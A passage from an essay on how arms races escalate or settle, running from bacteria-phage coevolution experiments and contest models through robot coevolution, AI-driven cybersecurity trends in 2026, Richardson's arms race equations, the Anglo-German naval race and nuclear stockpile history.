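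Hall's longer experiment also used rich broth, and the arms race still slowed after 200 to 250 generations. The 12 transfers in the nutrient experiment covered fewer than 100 generations, when a race in rich broth is normally still escalating, so they don't show that plentiful food keeps a race going. Together, the two experiments suggest that plentiful food postpones the slowdown.

### In soil, contact mattered more than food

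In *Bacteria-Phage Antagonistic Coevolution in Soil*, Gómez and Buckling (2011) put *P. fluorescens* and its phage into soil, one of the bacterium's natural habitats, along with other microbes. The bacteria were more resistant to phages from the same point in the experiment than to earlier or later ones. Selection therefore fluctuated from early on, without the long arms race that the same pair has in broth. Resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness much more in soil than in broth, and Gómez and Buckling attributed the difference in selection to this.

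In The Scientist's *Evolution outside the lab*, Buckling cautioned that even this soil was not fully natural, because it held only some of the usual bacteria and lacked many of their enemies. But samples from living trees fit the same pattern. Jdeed and colleagues describe a study in which researchers collected phages from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees every month for half a year. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from their own time or the recent past, and late-season phages were no better overall than early ones.

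Soil also holds less food than broth, and bacteria and phages move through it slowly, so they meet less often. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, tested the effects of both. They left some soil undisturbed, stirred some once a day, and shook some continuously in water. Selection fluctuated in the undisturbed and daily-stirred soil, while the shaken soil produced an arms race. When they added nutrients to the soil in a separate test, the bacteria multiplied and became more resistant, but selection still fluctuated.

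This is a problem for a simple account in which more resources mean more escalation. The likely reason is that the number of phages fell, so the extra food did not bring more contact. The comparison has weaknesses, though. Shaking soil in water changes more than the rate of contact, and here it increased the number of bacteria. The test for an arms race used samples from only three dates within two weeks, too short a period to rule out a cycle.

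In *The Impact of Resource Availability on Bacterial Resistance to Phages in Soil*, Gómez, Bennie and colleagues (2015) added a mixture to soil that imitated the sugars and acids plant roots release. The bacteria became about ten times as numerous and far more resistant to the phages around them. The phages did not improve to match, and they died out in four of the six populations. The extra resources mostly helped the bacteria. More resources drive an arms race only if both sides can use them to improve.

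Experiments in broth also raise doubts that nutrients matter because they increase contact between bacteria and phages. In the tests by Harrison and others, rich broth supported about twice as many bacteria as broth diluted tenfold, but no more phages. A bacterium's risk of infection depends on how many phages surround it, so extra contact probably mattered less in those tubes than the fact that resistance reduced bacterial fitness less, or that more new mutations arose.

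### When the food supply rises and falls

Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013), in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, tested whether the timing of the nutrient supply matters as well as its size. They moved populations of *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 back and forth between rich broth and broth one-tenth as strong, switching at every transfer, every second transfer or every fourth. Other populations stayed in broth midway in strength between the two. Each treatment had six populations and lasted 16 transfers, about 120 generations.

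Populations whose food supply switched at every transfer evolved resistance most slowly and ended with the narrowest resistance ranges. Those whose supply switched at every fourth transfer evolved resistance faster than populations with a constant supply, but ended with narrower ranges than they did. The course of the arms race therefore depended on how long each period of plentiful food lasted, even when the average amount of food was the same.

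Harrison and colleagues looked for the reason by measuring how long a useful mutation takes to spread through a whole population. They mixed equal numbers of ordinary bacteria and a version that turns blue on a special medium. When a resistance mutation arises in one version and spreads, that version spreads with it, so a sudden shift in colour shows that a mutation is spreading. In rich broth with phages, one colour took over after about 3.5 transfers on average, while in weak broth neither did within ten.

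Four transfers of plenty are therefore just long enough for a defence to spread. A single transfer is too short, and the shortage that follows selects against the few bacteria with the costly new defence. This explanation fits the results well, but the researchers measured the spread of mutations only under a constant supply, not in the populations whose supply switched.

Variation from place to place can have the opposite effect. Harrison and colleagues cite experiments in which a little migration from rich populations to poor ones made the poor ones evolve almost as fast as the rich. Koskella and Brockhurst report that migration of less than about 1 per cent per generation can speed up a race because it brings in useful mutations. Migration of more than about 10 per cent makes the populations too alike for this to help. Where competitors can acquire each other's improvements, the best-supplied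 competitor may determine how fast they all improve.

### More than one opponent

Most of these experiments paired one bacterium with one phage. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, added a second phage that differed from the first by only eight small genetic changes and was probably a stray from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. They grew *P. fluorescens* with either phage alone or with both together for 12 days, with 12 populations per treatment.

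With either phage alone, the bacteria and the phage evolved in an arms race. With both, the bacteria quickly became resistant and then stopped improving, while the phages continued to get better at infecting them. At the end of the measurements, phages from the same point in time could infect a larger share of the bacteria than at the start. Castledine and colleagues suggest that few mutations protect against both phages, or that the mutations that do reduce the bacteria's fitness too much. In an earlier test, none of the bacteria that had become resistant to the second phage could resist the first. The experiment did not measure the loss of fitness, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

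In the longer races both sides levelled off, but here the bacteria stopped escalating while the viruses continued, at least for a time. A trait can therefore stop increasing while the organism that has it is still falling behind, and a researcher who saw only the bacteria might conclude that the race had settled.

Facing several opponents does not always have this effect. In *Sequential phage delivery can outperform cocktails by delaying cross-resistance evolution*, bacteria exposed first to one particular phage soon evolved resistance that also protected them against another phage they had not yet met. When the other phage came first, this broad resistance evolved late or not at all. Exposure to both phages together gave results in between. The researchers traced some of the broad resistance to mutations in a single gene that controls a surface molecule, and confirmed that these mutations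 protected the bacteria with little disadvantage to them. A second opponent is much less of a constraint when such a mutation can evolve.

### Races that end in extinction

Cost matters less when one side dies out. In *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016) grew 24 populations of the bacterium *P. fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 for 20 transfers, in rich broth or broth a hundred times weaker. They shook half the tubes for one minute every half-hour. The table shows how many populations lost their phages.

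| | Still | Shaken |
|---|---|---|
| Rich broth | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Weak broth | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The bacteria never died out. Wright and colleagues had expected phages to be in most danger in shaken tubes of rich broth, where the arms race should be most intense. Shaking did increase the danger, but richer broth did not. In weak broth, the phages survived only where bacteria they could still infect became common again.

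Earlier work had found the reverse, with phages dying out in the richest broth and surviving in weaker broth. Wright and colleagues reconcile the results by noting that their own weak broth was much weaker. In very rich broth, bacteria evolve new defences quickly, so the phages need new mutations more often. Very poor broth supports fewer phages, so fewer mutations arise. In either case, the phages may not produce the mutation they need in time. The method may have exaggerated the phages' risk of dying out in weak broth, because moving 1 per cent of a small population to a new tube carries over fewer individuals.

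Two further studies support this explanation. Zhao, Hao and Zhang (2017), in *Stability of A Coevolving Host-parasite System Peaks at Intermediate Productivity*, found the fewest extinctions and the smallest population swings when the food supply was intermediate. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *More extinction driven by the Red Queen in smaller habitats*, found that phages in smaller habitats were more likely to die out and that the survivors were less infectious. Large populations produce more mutations, which helps the phages make up for their disadvantage.

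Long races may also be unusual when many species live together. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* describes an experiment in which several bacteria, each with its own phage, grew separately or as a community. Only one pair lasted eight weeks under both conditions, so the researchers could not study a longer race in the others.

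### How far the results apply

Jdeed and colleagues reviewed more than fifty studies of bacteria and phages from the past twenty years and concluded that arms races are typically short and fade as costs rise. Much of the evidence on how races change over time comes from one pair, *P. fluorescens* and Φ2, so the studies are less independent than their number suggests. Researchers often use this pair because it keeps coevolving in the laboratory, so results from it may overstate how long arms races last. Other pairs might also slow down for different reasons. For example, some bacteria defend themselves by storing a piece of a phage's DNA and destroying anything that matches it. A phage can escape by changing the matching part of its own DNA, so in these pairs the phage may have the easier task.

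Although a few hundred generations is a long experiment, it is a short time in evolution. Hall's populations levelled off, but no one knows whether they would have stayed there. The *Salmonella* experiment suggests that bacteria can eventually evolve less burdensome defences, and the lambda experiment shows that phages can evolve a new way to infect them. Either change could restart the escalation but might be too rare to appear in most experiments.

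The tests also concern one kind of trait, resistance range, which has a natural maximum because a bacterium cannot resist more than all the phages it meets. Traits such as size or speed have no such obvious maximum, and their best level may be much further away. A broad range can also arise without a steady accumulation of improvements. Jdeed and colleagues describe cases in which ranges broadened as in an arms race, but the most successful types came from rare lineages that had survived from early in the race.

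The experiments provide the least evidence about resources that grow because of the competition. The researchers decided how much broth each tube received, regardless of which side was ahead, so neither the bacteria nor the phages could increase the supply by winning. Vermeij's burrowing clams do increase their supply by winning, and AI companies try to do so when they attract investment. The experiments can show how a race responds to a supply that the rivals do not control.

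## Does the biological mechanism carry over to artificial and human rivals?

The contest model in which two trees stop growing at 12.5 metres applies to any two rivals, biological or not, that respond to each other, use resources to build, and stop when the next step would lose them more than they gain. Evidence from shells, snakes and bacteria can therefore apply to companies, governments and computer programs, but only as far as these meet the same conditions. People and machines can also do several things that these organisms cannot.

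### Four conditions for the comparison

First, the rivals must respond to each other, which is only partly true of AI progress. Customers pay for better systems regardless of who else sells them, so a company without competitors would still have a reason to improve its models, though probably a weaker one. Rivalry therefore explains the speed of progress better than it explains why progress happens at all. The condition holds best in computer security, where attackers look for ways past the latest defence and defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

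Second, a higher level must impose a greater burden. With any given method this is true of AI, since each further gain takes several times as much computing as the last. But organisms also bear a burden for as long as they have the trait. Every snail has to grow its own shell, and a highly resistant snake is slower whether or not it ever meets a newt, so selection can remove the trait once it stops being useful. A company likewise pays for every answer a large model gives, but it can switch to a smaller model and still know how to build the large one. Costs can therefore stop a rise in AI capability, but they are less likely to reverse it.

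Third, a resource budget must limit the effort. An animal can use only the energy it has eaten or stored. A company can spend money it hopes to earn later, as long as investors also expect it to earn that money, and a government can tax or borrow. These budgets are looser than an animal's, but they can shrink suddenly when expectations change. Chips and electricity limit AI developers more like food limits animals, because developers can use only what is available now.

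Fourth, rivals that escalate too far must drop out. Natural selection keeps escalation in check by removing individuals that go too far, but markets do this slowly. A start-up can run out of money, but a large company can cover its AI losses with profits from elsewhere for years. States seldom disappear because they bought too many weapons. Planners can also calculate when to stop, without anyone going bankrupt. The danger is that rivals will overestimate the prize while someone else covers their losses, so that neither calculation nor bankruptcy stops the race.

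For AI companies, the first two conditions hold fairly well, the third loosely and the fourth weakly. Costs should still matter, but the race could continue well past the point where costs would have stopped an animal.

### What organisms cannot do

Natural selection cannot favor a trait that is harmful now for the sake of a later benefit. The phages that attacked *E. coli* needed a rare mutation and could not work toward it. Engineers can spend years on a method that brings no benefit until it works, so a missing innovation is less likely to end their race. Foresight also lets rivals prepare for weapons that nobody has built yet, which can start a race before there is anything to respond to. But planners can also foresee that a race will do them more harm than good and stop early, or try to agree on a limit.

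Rivals also copy each other. The faster they copy, the harder it is for one side to pull away and the smaller the reward for going first. Suppose a new method costs 10 units to develop and earns 2 a month until rivals copy it. If copying takes a year, the inventor earns 24 and makes a profit of 14. If it takes four months, the inventor earns 8 and loses 2.

A handful of companies lead AI development, so chance matters more than it does in large populations. One failed training run or change of management could alter the outcome. Even in Wright and colleagues' experiment, where each tube held millions of competitors, phages died out in some tubes and survived in others under the same conditions. Chance makes any single race a poor guide to what usually happens, but it doesn't make escalation or settling more likely.

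The largest difference is that AI capability can make further capability easier to develop. A thick shell doesn't help a snail's offspring grow a thicker one, and a toxin doesn't help newts evolve a better toxin. The nearest biological parallels are indirect, such as bacteria that evolve higher mutation rates. This can speed up later adaptation, although most of the extra mutations are harmful.

The contest model gives an idea of what such feedback would do. Let the two trees divide 100 units of light as before, but let the total cost of growing to x metres be 2·xᵖ. If p is 1, every metre costs the same. If p is below 1, each metre is cheaper than the one before, as it would be for AI if each gain made the next one easier. Two equal rivals stop when

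V/(4x) = 2p·xᵖ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by x/p shows that each then pays V/(4p) in total.

| Total cost of x metres | Height of each | Cost to each | Left for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x² | 2.5 m | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 2·x | 12.5 m | 25 | 25 |
| 2·x^0.75 | 43 m | 33 | 17 |
| 2·√x | 625 m | 50 | 0 |

When steps take fewer resources, the rivals reach much higher levels and use up more of the prize. With the square root, each rival spends everything it wins. If the resources needed rose any more slowly with level, either rival would do better to drop out, and there would be no stable shared level, as in some versions of Parker's game. Strong feedback therefore pushes a race toward very high levels and then toward breakdown, unless the prize grows too. The model leaves out time and assumes that steps can keep getting easier, which physical limits may prevent.

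The fossil record's bias toward survivors may also make arms races look safer than they are, because a race that quickly destroyed both sides would probably leave no trace. The record's long stable periods are therefore weak evidence that a new kind of race will not end badly soon after it begins.

### Robots that hunt and flee

Experiments with robots and programs fall between biology and human competition. The rivals are artificial, but researchers can rerun the race and test each generation against opponents from any other generation, as they do with frozen bacteria.

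In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) evolved small neural networks to control two small wheeled robots, mostly in simulation. The predator had a simple camera. The prey could move twice as fast but sensed only objects within 3 or 4 centimetres. They met in a square arena 47 centimetres wide, and the predator won if it touched the prey within 500 steps. Each species had 100 controllers, whose connection strengths could mutate. In each of 100 generations, the 20 best controllers of each species had five offspring each. The researchers ran the experiment ten times.

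They then tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all 100 generations. In an arms race, later robots should beat more of them. On average, they did not. The robots had gone round in a circle:

- Predators that chased caught prey that sat still.
- Prey began to move fast, and the slower predators could no longer catch them.
- Predators stopped chasing and waited for the prey to come close.
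- Prey went back to sitting still, which made chasing worthwhile again.

In the best run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later and came back at generations 58 and 98. Each change helped against current opponents but removed abilities that had worked against others.

Nolfi and Floreano then changed the conditions one at a time.

| Setup | Average result over ten runs |
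|---|---|
| Original arena, opponents from the last ten generations | No general improvement |
| Opponents drawn from all earlier generations | Both sides improved |
| Prey with a camera too | Both sides improved |
| Five different arenas | Slight improvement, in the first 20 generations only |

Better senses helped because the prey could refine a strategy instead of abandoning it. Testing against old opponents helped because a robot that had lost an old ability no longer did well. But when the prey had cameras, robots that had trained against all past opponents tended to lose to robots that had trained only against recent ones.

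When the researchers held an improved champion robot fixed and evolved new opponents from scratch, the opponents usually learned to beat it quickly. They often failed only in a more complex setup, where new predators caught the champion prey less than 15 per cent of the time in eight of ten attempts. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that an arms race needs a strategy that works against all opponents and that evolution can reach by modifying existing strategies. Where no such strategy exists, cycling through strategies is the best response.

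*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) ran a similar contest for 150,000 generations instead of 100, five times under each set of rules. With ordinary coevolution, the robots kept improving against their current opponents but showed no lasting general improvement. Simione and Nolfi then added a filter. They trained a few robots against ten opponents, tested them against all 80 in the rival population, and discarded those that had improved against the ten but did badly against the rest.

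With the filter, general ability rose for a long time. On a scale from 0 to 1, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The gains became too small to detect after about 80,000 generations for predators and 120,000 for prey. With only five runs, the tests could have missed small improvements after that.

AI developers test a new model on a wide range of tasks and compare it with older models, so they can reject a version that has gained one skill by losing several others. Nature has no archive of past organisms for such comparisons, so AI competition should be less prone to cycling than competition between organisms. This protection depends on the tests, because a model can improve on the benchmarks its makers watch and get worse at something they don't measure.

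### Hide-and-seek and Core War

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) is a well-known early example of learning through competition. Simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point when no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and seekers received the opposite score. Neither side earned points for using the objects.

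The agents went through six stages, beginning with simple running and chasing. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers expected this fourth stage to be the last. But by 380 million games, the seekers had found that they could stand on a box and move it across the floor, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

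This looks like an arms race, but the agents gained little ability outside the game. The researchers tested them on five other tasks, such as remembering a location or building a shelter. Agents with hide-and-seek experience did better than both comparison groups on three of the five, and only slightly. Baker and colleagues also thought the race had probably ended, because this simple world offered no further strategies, but they had already been wrong once about which stage would be the last. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, places the experiment in a line of work that later moved on to language models.

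*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to be the last one running. In each round, the language model wrote and modified programs until one did well against the earlier champions. That program then joined the opponents for the next round.

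The researchers first tried a single round against each of 294 human-written programs. Of these, 96 per cent lost to or drew with at least one evolved program. But the average evolved program beat or drew with only 28 per cent, so most were specialists. In the main experiment, the team ran many rounds from 96 different starting programs and tested the champions on 317 human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution. The champions became more general over the rounds, and one of the best beat 80 per cent of these opponents.

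Memory of past opponents again reduced cycling. When each new program faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77 per cent. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained different. Their behaviour changed less with each round. They may have been approaching a limit, but the design would produce some slowing by itself, since each new champion is a smaller part of a growing list. The experiment is also only a partial test of coevolution, because the old champions never change in response to new ones. The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, though larger ones had not done significantly better in early trials.

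General ability can therefore rise through competition between artificial rivals, but competition alone doesn't ensure it. It rose most reliably when the rivals had room to improve and when something stopped them from forgetting. AI companies meet both conditions at present. However, greater ability didn't require more resources in any of these experiments. A cleverer robot did not need a larger brain or more food, so the slowdowns came from the rules, the simple surroundings or the fixed size of the controllers. The experiments provide evidence about escalation and cycling, but almost none about whether resource demands make a race settle.

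### Attack and defence in computer security

Computer security has both costs and opponents that respond, and it is the human contest most like the one between bacteria and phages. An attacker, like a phage, needs one way in, and a defender can block the attack by changing the part the attacker relies on.

The resemblance between computer security and the arms race of bacteria and phages has limits. A lytic phage usually kills the bacterium it infects, while most companies survive a break-in, so companies are under less pressure to defend themselves. One programmer's fix can protect every user of a program, whereas a resistance mutation usually spreads only to the bacterium's descendants. Biologists also have to thaw frozen bacteria to test a modern phage against old defences, but attackers can find ten-year-old software still running.

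Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this race as a contest between one attacker and one defender who both invest in AI. The chance of a successful break-in is

q = q₀·h / (q₀·h + (1 − q₀)·(1 + δ·d·s))

Here q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, d is the defender's investment, and s is the breadth of the warning signals the defender can see. The attacker's investment raises h, the power of the attacks, and lowers δ, the protection the defender gets from each unit of its own investment. Bono calls this second effect the adversarial discount, because attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet.

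Suppose the chance starts at 20 per cent. The defender invests 3 units, with δ and s both equal to 1, and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. The attacker then invests enough to double h and halve δ, and the chance rises to about 17 per cent. Both sides have invested, and the defender is almost back where it started, much as the Red Queen hypothesis would predict.

To compare the two sides, Bono divides the effect of one more unit of attack by the effect of one more unit of defence. At the start of the race, this ratio is

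R₀ = α·N^ρ / (δ₀·s·(1 + γ·(N − 1)))

A value above 1 means that the next unit helps the attacker more. It doesn't tell us who is winning. The ratio has six parts:

- α is how much the first unit of AI strengthens an attack.
- N is the number of separate systems the defender must protect.
- ρ is how thinly the defender's attention spreads as systems multiply, from 0 (no thinning) to 1 (a fixed amount divided among them all).
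- δ₀ is how well defensive AI works before attackers adapt to it.
- s is the breadth of the warning signals.
- γ is how far a warning from one system helps to protect the others, from 0 to 1.

The last part matters most for a large organisation. The table takes α as 0.5, δ₀ and s as 1, and ρ as 1.

| Sharing of warnings (γ) | 1 system | 10 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50 |
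| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each new system shifts the balance toward the attacker when no warnings are shared, but the number of systems makes no difference when all warnings are shared. Bono argues that companies will share too few warnings with each other, because most of the benefit goes to others, and will spend too much on private defences that send attackers to someone else. He presents this as an economic argument and did not derive it from the model.

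The model also predicts that the race settles. If attackers get diminishing returns from AI and don't wear down defences too quickly, there is at most one level at which both sides keep investing. If that level is the only resting point and both sides adjust gradually, they approach it from any starting point. Attackers who adapt poorly stop using AI, which leaves the defender fairly safe. If attackers adapt well, both sides keep investing heavily at a level that suits neither. If attackers wear down defences very fast, there can be several resting points, and the outcome may depend on where the race began.

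This prediction assumes fixed conditions, but the power and price of AI tools, both inputs to the model, are changing quickly. Each improvement in AI moves the resting point, just as trees would settle at a different height if wood took less energy to grow. The rivals could therefore spend years pursuing a level that keeps changing.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited in 2026

The clearest change in 2026 is in the number of software flaws found. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches.

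Attackers are also exploiting more flaws, but estimates of the increase differ. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws exploited stayed at about 1.4 per cent, so if the total has doubled, the number exploited has too. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Cisco's security researchers at Talos found the smallest increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent.

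These organisations use different lists, and a flaw can count as exploited whether attackers used it once or a million times. None of the figures measures how many break-ins succeeded. They show that both attackers and defenders have become more active, but not which side has the advantage.

Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws, at least in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the project's public record of 37,966 findings, only 217 of which were labelled "fixed". Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some findings also create work without improving security.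 The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

The record makes defence look slower than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only open-source software and leaves out what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. A later count, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), is also higher, with 629 confirmed repairs for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about one in eight. The 18,000 issues in the title were in Anthropic's own systems, which the company could change itself. Finding flaws seems to limit defenders less than the shortage of people who can check a report, write a safe repair and install it.

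Two papers model this shortage. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes unrepaired flaws as a queue, which grows substantially if AI speeds up discovery and attack but not repair. Its successor, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), finds that discovery and repair are separate bottlenecks, so relieving one can leave the other as the limit.

Talos expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through the existing code. That would be a simple kind of settling, since a program contains a limited number of flaws. But programmers keep writing new code, and AI now helps them write more of it. The number of flaws would stay low only if new programs had fewer flaws or developers found them before release.

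Direct contests between AI attackers and AI defenders are still rare. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 of them, in which the defenders repaired 54 per cent of the flaws and the attackers got in through 28 per cent. When defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the sides are equal. Even if they were equal at one moment, that wouldn't show that the race had settled.

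The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and says the answer depends partly on decisions about research funding, standards for security tools and who may use the most capable models. Bacteria cannot make such decisions to change their own arms race. Project Glasswing was an attempt to favor defenders by letting them search for flaws with a powerful model first, but this helps only if someone repairs the flaws before attackers find them.

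## What has limited military arms races, and whether AI loosens the limits

States have competed in warships, armies and missiles for much longer than in software, and they left records of what they built and spent. Some of these races ended in war, some in treaties, and others faded when one side could not keep up. AI could change how such races end if it weakens the limits on states.

### Richardson's model

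Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the best known of them, in which the arms of two countries, x and y, change at the rates

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

Each country adds arms in proportion to its rival's (at rates k and l) and cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own (at rates a and b). It also adds a fixed amount each year (g and h) because of a grievance, such as lost territory.

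Suppose a and b are 1, both grievances are 10, and k and l are 0.5. When both countries have 20 units of arms, each adds 10 a year because of its rival and 10 because of its grievance, and cuts 20 because of the burden, so nothing changes. If k and l are 1.2 instead, each adds 24 and 10 and cuts 20, so it gains 14 a year. When both have 100 units, each gains 30 a year. The table shows what happens when both countries start with no arms.

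| Years | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.5 | Arms of each country, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 319 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 2,680 |

Setting both rates of change to zero gives the level at which the first country stops:

x = (b·g + k·h) / (a·b − k·l)

If a·b is greater than k·l, the burdens outweigh the reactions and the race settles, but if k·l is greater, it escalates without limit. A race that settles can still reach a very high level. In the example, raising k and l from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the stopping point from 20 units to 100, and raising them to 0.99 moves it to 1,000.

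A third country can turn a stable race into a runaway one. If k and l are 0.6, two countries settle at 25 units each. If three countries all react to each other at this rate, each country responds to two rivals, so its combined reaction rate is 1.2 and the race follows the right-hand column of the table.

In the contest model, rivals weigh the gain from each step against its cost. Richardson's countries only react, and he said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The burden of arms slows a country's buildup, but nothing in the equations stops the country from spending more than it has.

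Historical data give the model only modest support. Richardson tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and found that it grew exponentially, as in a runaway race. But Smith points out that spending could grow the same way if each country were responding to its own arms industry, or if both were responding to a third country. Surveys of later work found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

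Even a good fit would not show that cost had limited a race. The terms a and b might measure economic exhaustion, as Richardson thought, but they might equally measure how quickly a country moves toward a target it has set or how slowly its bureaucracy works. To find out what stopped a particular race, we have to look at what its governments did.

### Britain and Germany at sea

Germany began to challenge British sea power with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. According to Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted two capital ships, the largest kind of warship, for every three that Britain had. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, whose heavy guns made older battleships obsolete. Germany then planned to build three large ships of the new type a year, and four a year from 1908. Britain responded in 1909 with a massive building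 programme. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (faster ships with similar guns) in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British number, which was short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted.

Cost limited Germany more than Britain. The British government raised new taxes to pay for its ships, which caused a constitutional crisis, while domestic political obstacles made it hard for the German government to do the same. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled that the British had at first thought Germany's budget too small for a first-class fleet. Germany did build one, but could not pay for enough ships to catch up.

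The German army also needed money. The political scientist Huntington (1958) notes in *Arms Races* that the navy's demands had prevented any large increase in the army for about a decade. In 1911 German leaders realised that they had fallen behind France and Russia on land, and when the naval race slackened in 1912 they went back to expanding the army. Germany's military effort therefore shifted to a race on land rather than settling overall, and that race ended in war in 1914. It is hard to separate the army's role in slowing the naval race from the role of cost, because Germany could have afforded the fleet more easily if it had not also needed a large army.

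No treaty ended the Anglo-German naval race. Britain wanted an agreement that would preserve its lead cheaply, Germany refused to accept permanent inferiority, and a British minister's visit to Berlin in February 1912 failed to produce a deal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came after Germany had lost its fleet. It restrained a new race among Britain, the United States and Japan for a while, although the British and Americans kept competing in cruisers until another treaty in 1930. In 1934 Japan decided it would no longer accept a smaller navy, and its race with the United States ended in war.

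The British and German figures also overstate how much the two countries were reacting to each other. Bönker explains that until well after 1906 Britain built ships mainly with France and Russia in mind, and many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the German threat as a reason for British policy.

Cost can also lead to a treaty. Argentina and Chile expanded their forces against each other from 1892, until both were short of money and neglecting public works. In 1901 Chile's president told the American minister to Chile that the burden was more than the country could bear. The next year the two countries agreed to limit their navies and submit their border disputes to arbitration. Huntington thinks this worked because the burden was about equally heavy on both sides, whereas a state that can easily afford a race usually refuses to end it.

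Huntington listed thirteen arms races between 1840 and his own time. When a journal reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors noted how each had turned out. Five had led to war after about five years on average, three had ended in agreements after about eleven, and four had petered out after about twenty. The remaining one, the nuclear race, was still going on. These figures seem to support Huntington's view that the danger of war falls as a race goes on, but they are limited evidence for it, because war itself cuts a race short and four of the five races that led to war led to the same one, the Second World War.

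### Why the nuclear stockpiles stopped growing

The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best test of whether cost, treaties or a sense of having enough can stop escalation, because the data on warhead numbers are unusually good. The American figures come from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). For the Soviet peak in 1986, TIME gives 40,159 warheads and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives more than 40,700. For recent years, the table excludes American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement.

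| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31,255 (peak) | Under 10,000 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | Over 40,000 (peak) |
| 2026 | About 3,700 | About 4,400 |

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that in 2026 the United States has 5,042 warheads and Russia has 5,420, including retired ones. China has about 620, and the world total is 12,187, down from about 70,300 in 1986.

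These figures do not fit Richardson's model, in which growth in one side's stockpile drives up the other's. Between 1967 and 1986 the Soviet stockpile more than quadrupled, but the American stockpile fell by a quarter.

The best explanation for the peak in the American nuclear stockpile is that officials decided they had enough. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists several estimates of the force needed to deter a Soviet attack. In 1960 General Maxwell Taylor thought a few hundred missiles would be enough. In 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the requirement at the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads. The United States already had more than 29,000 warheads of all sizes, many of them for battlefields or use at sea, so estimating what was enough did not by itself prevent an enormous excess.

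Threatening to destroy Soviet society gave McNamara a reason to cap long-range missiles, since beyond some point more warheads would add little. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, explains that he first considered aiming at Soviet weapons to limit the damage they could do. That goal set no limit on the number of American missiles, because the Soviet Union could respond to each new one by building more targets. McNamara settled on 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles.

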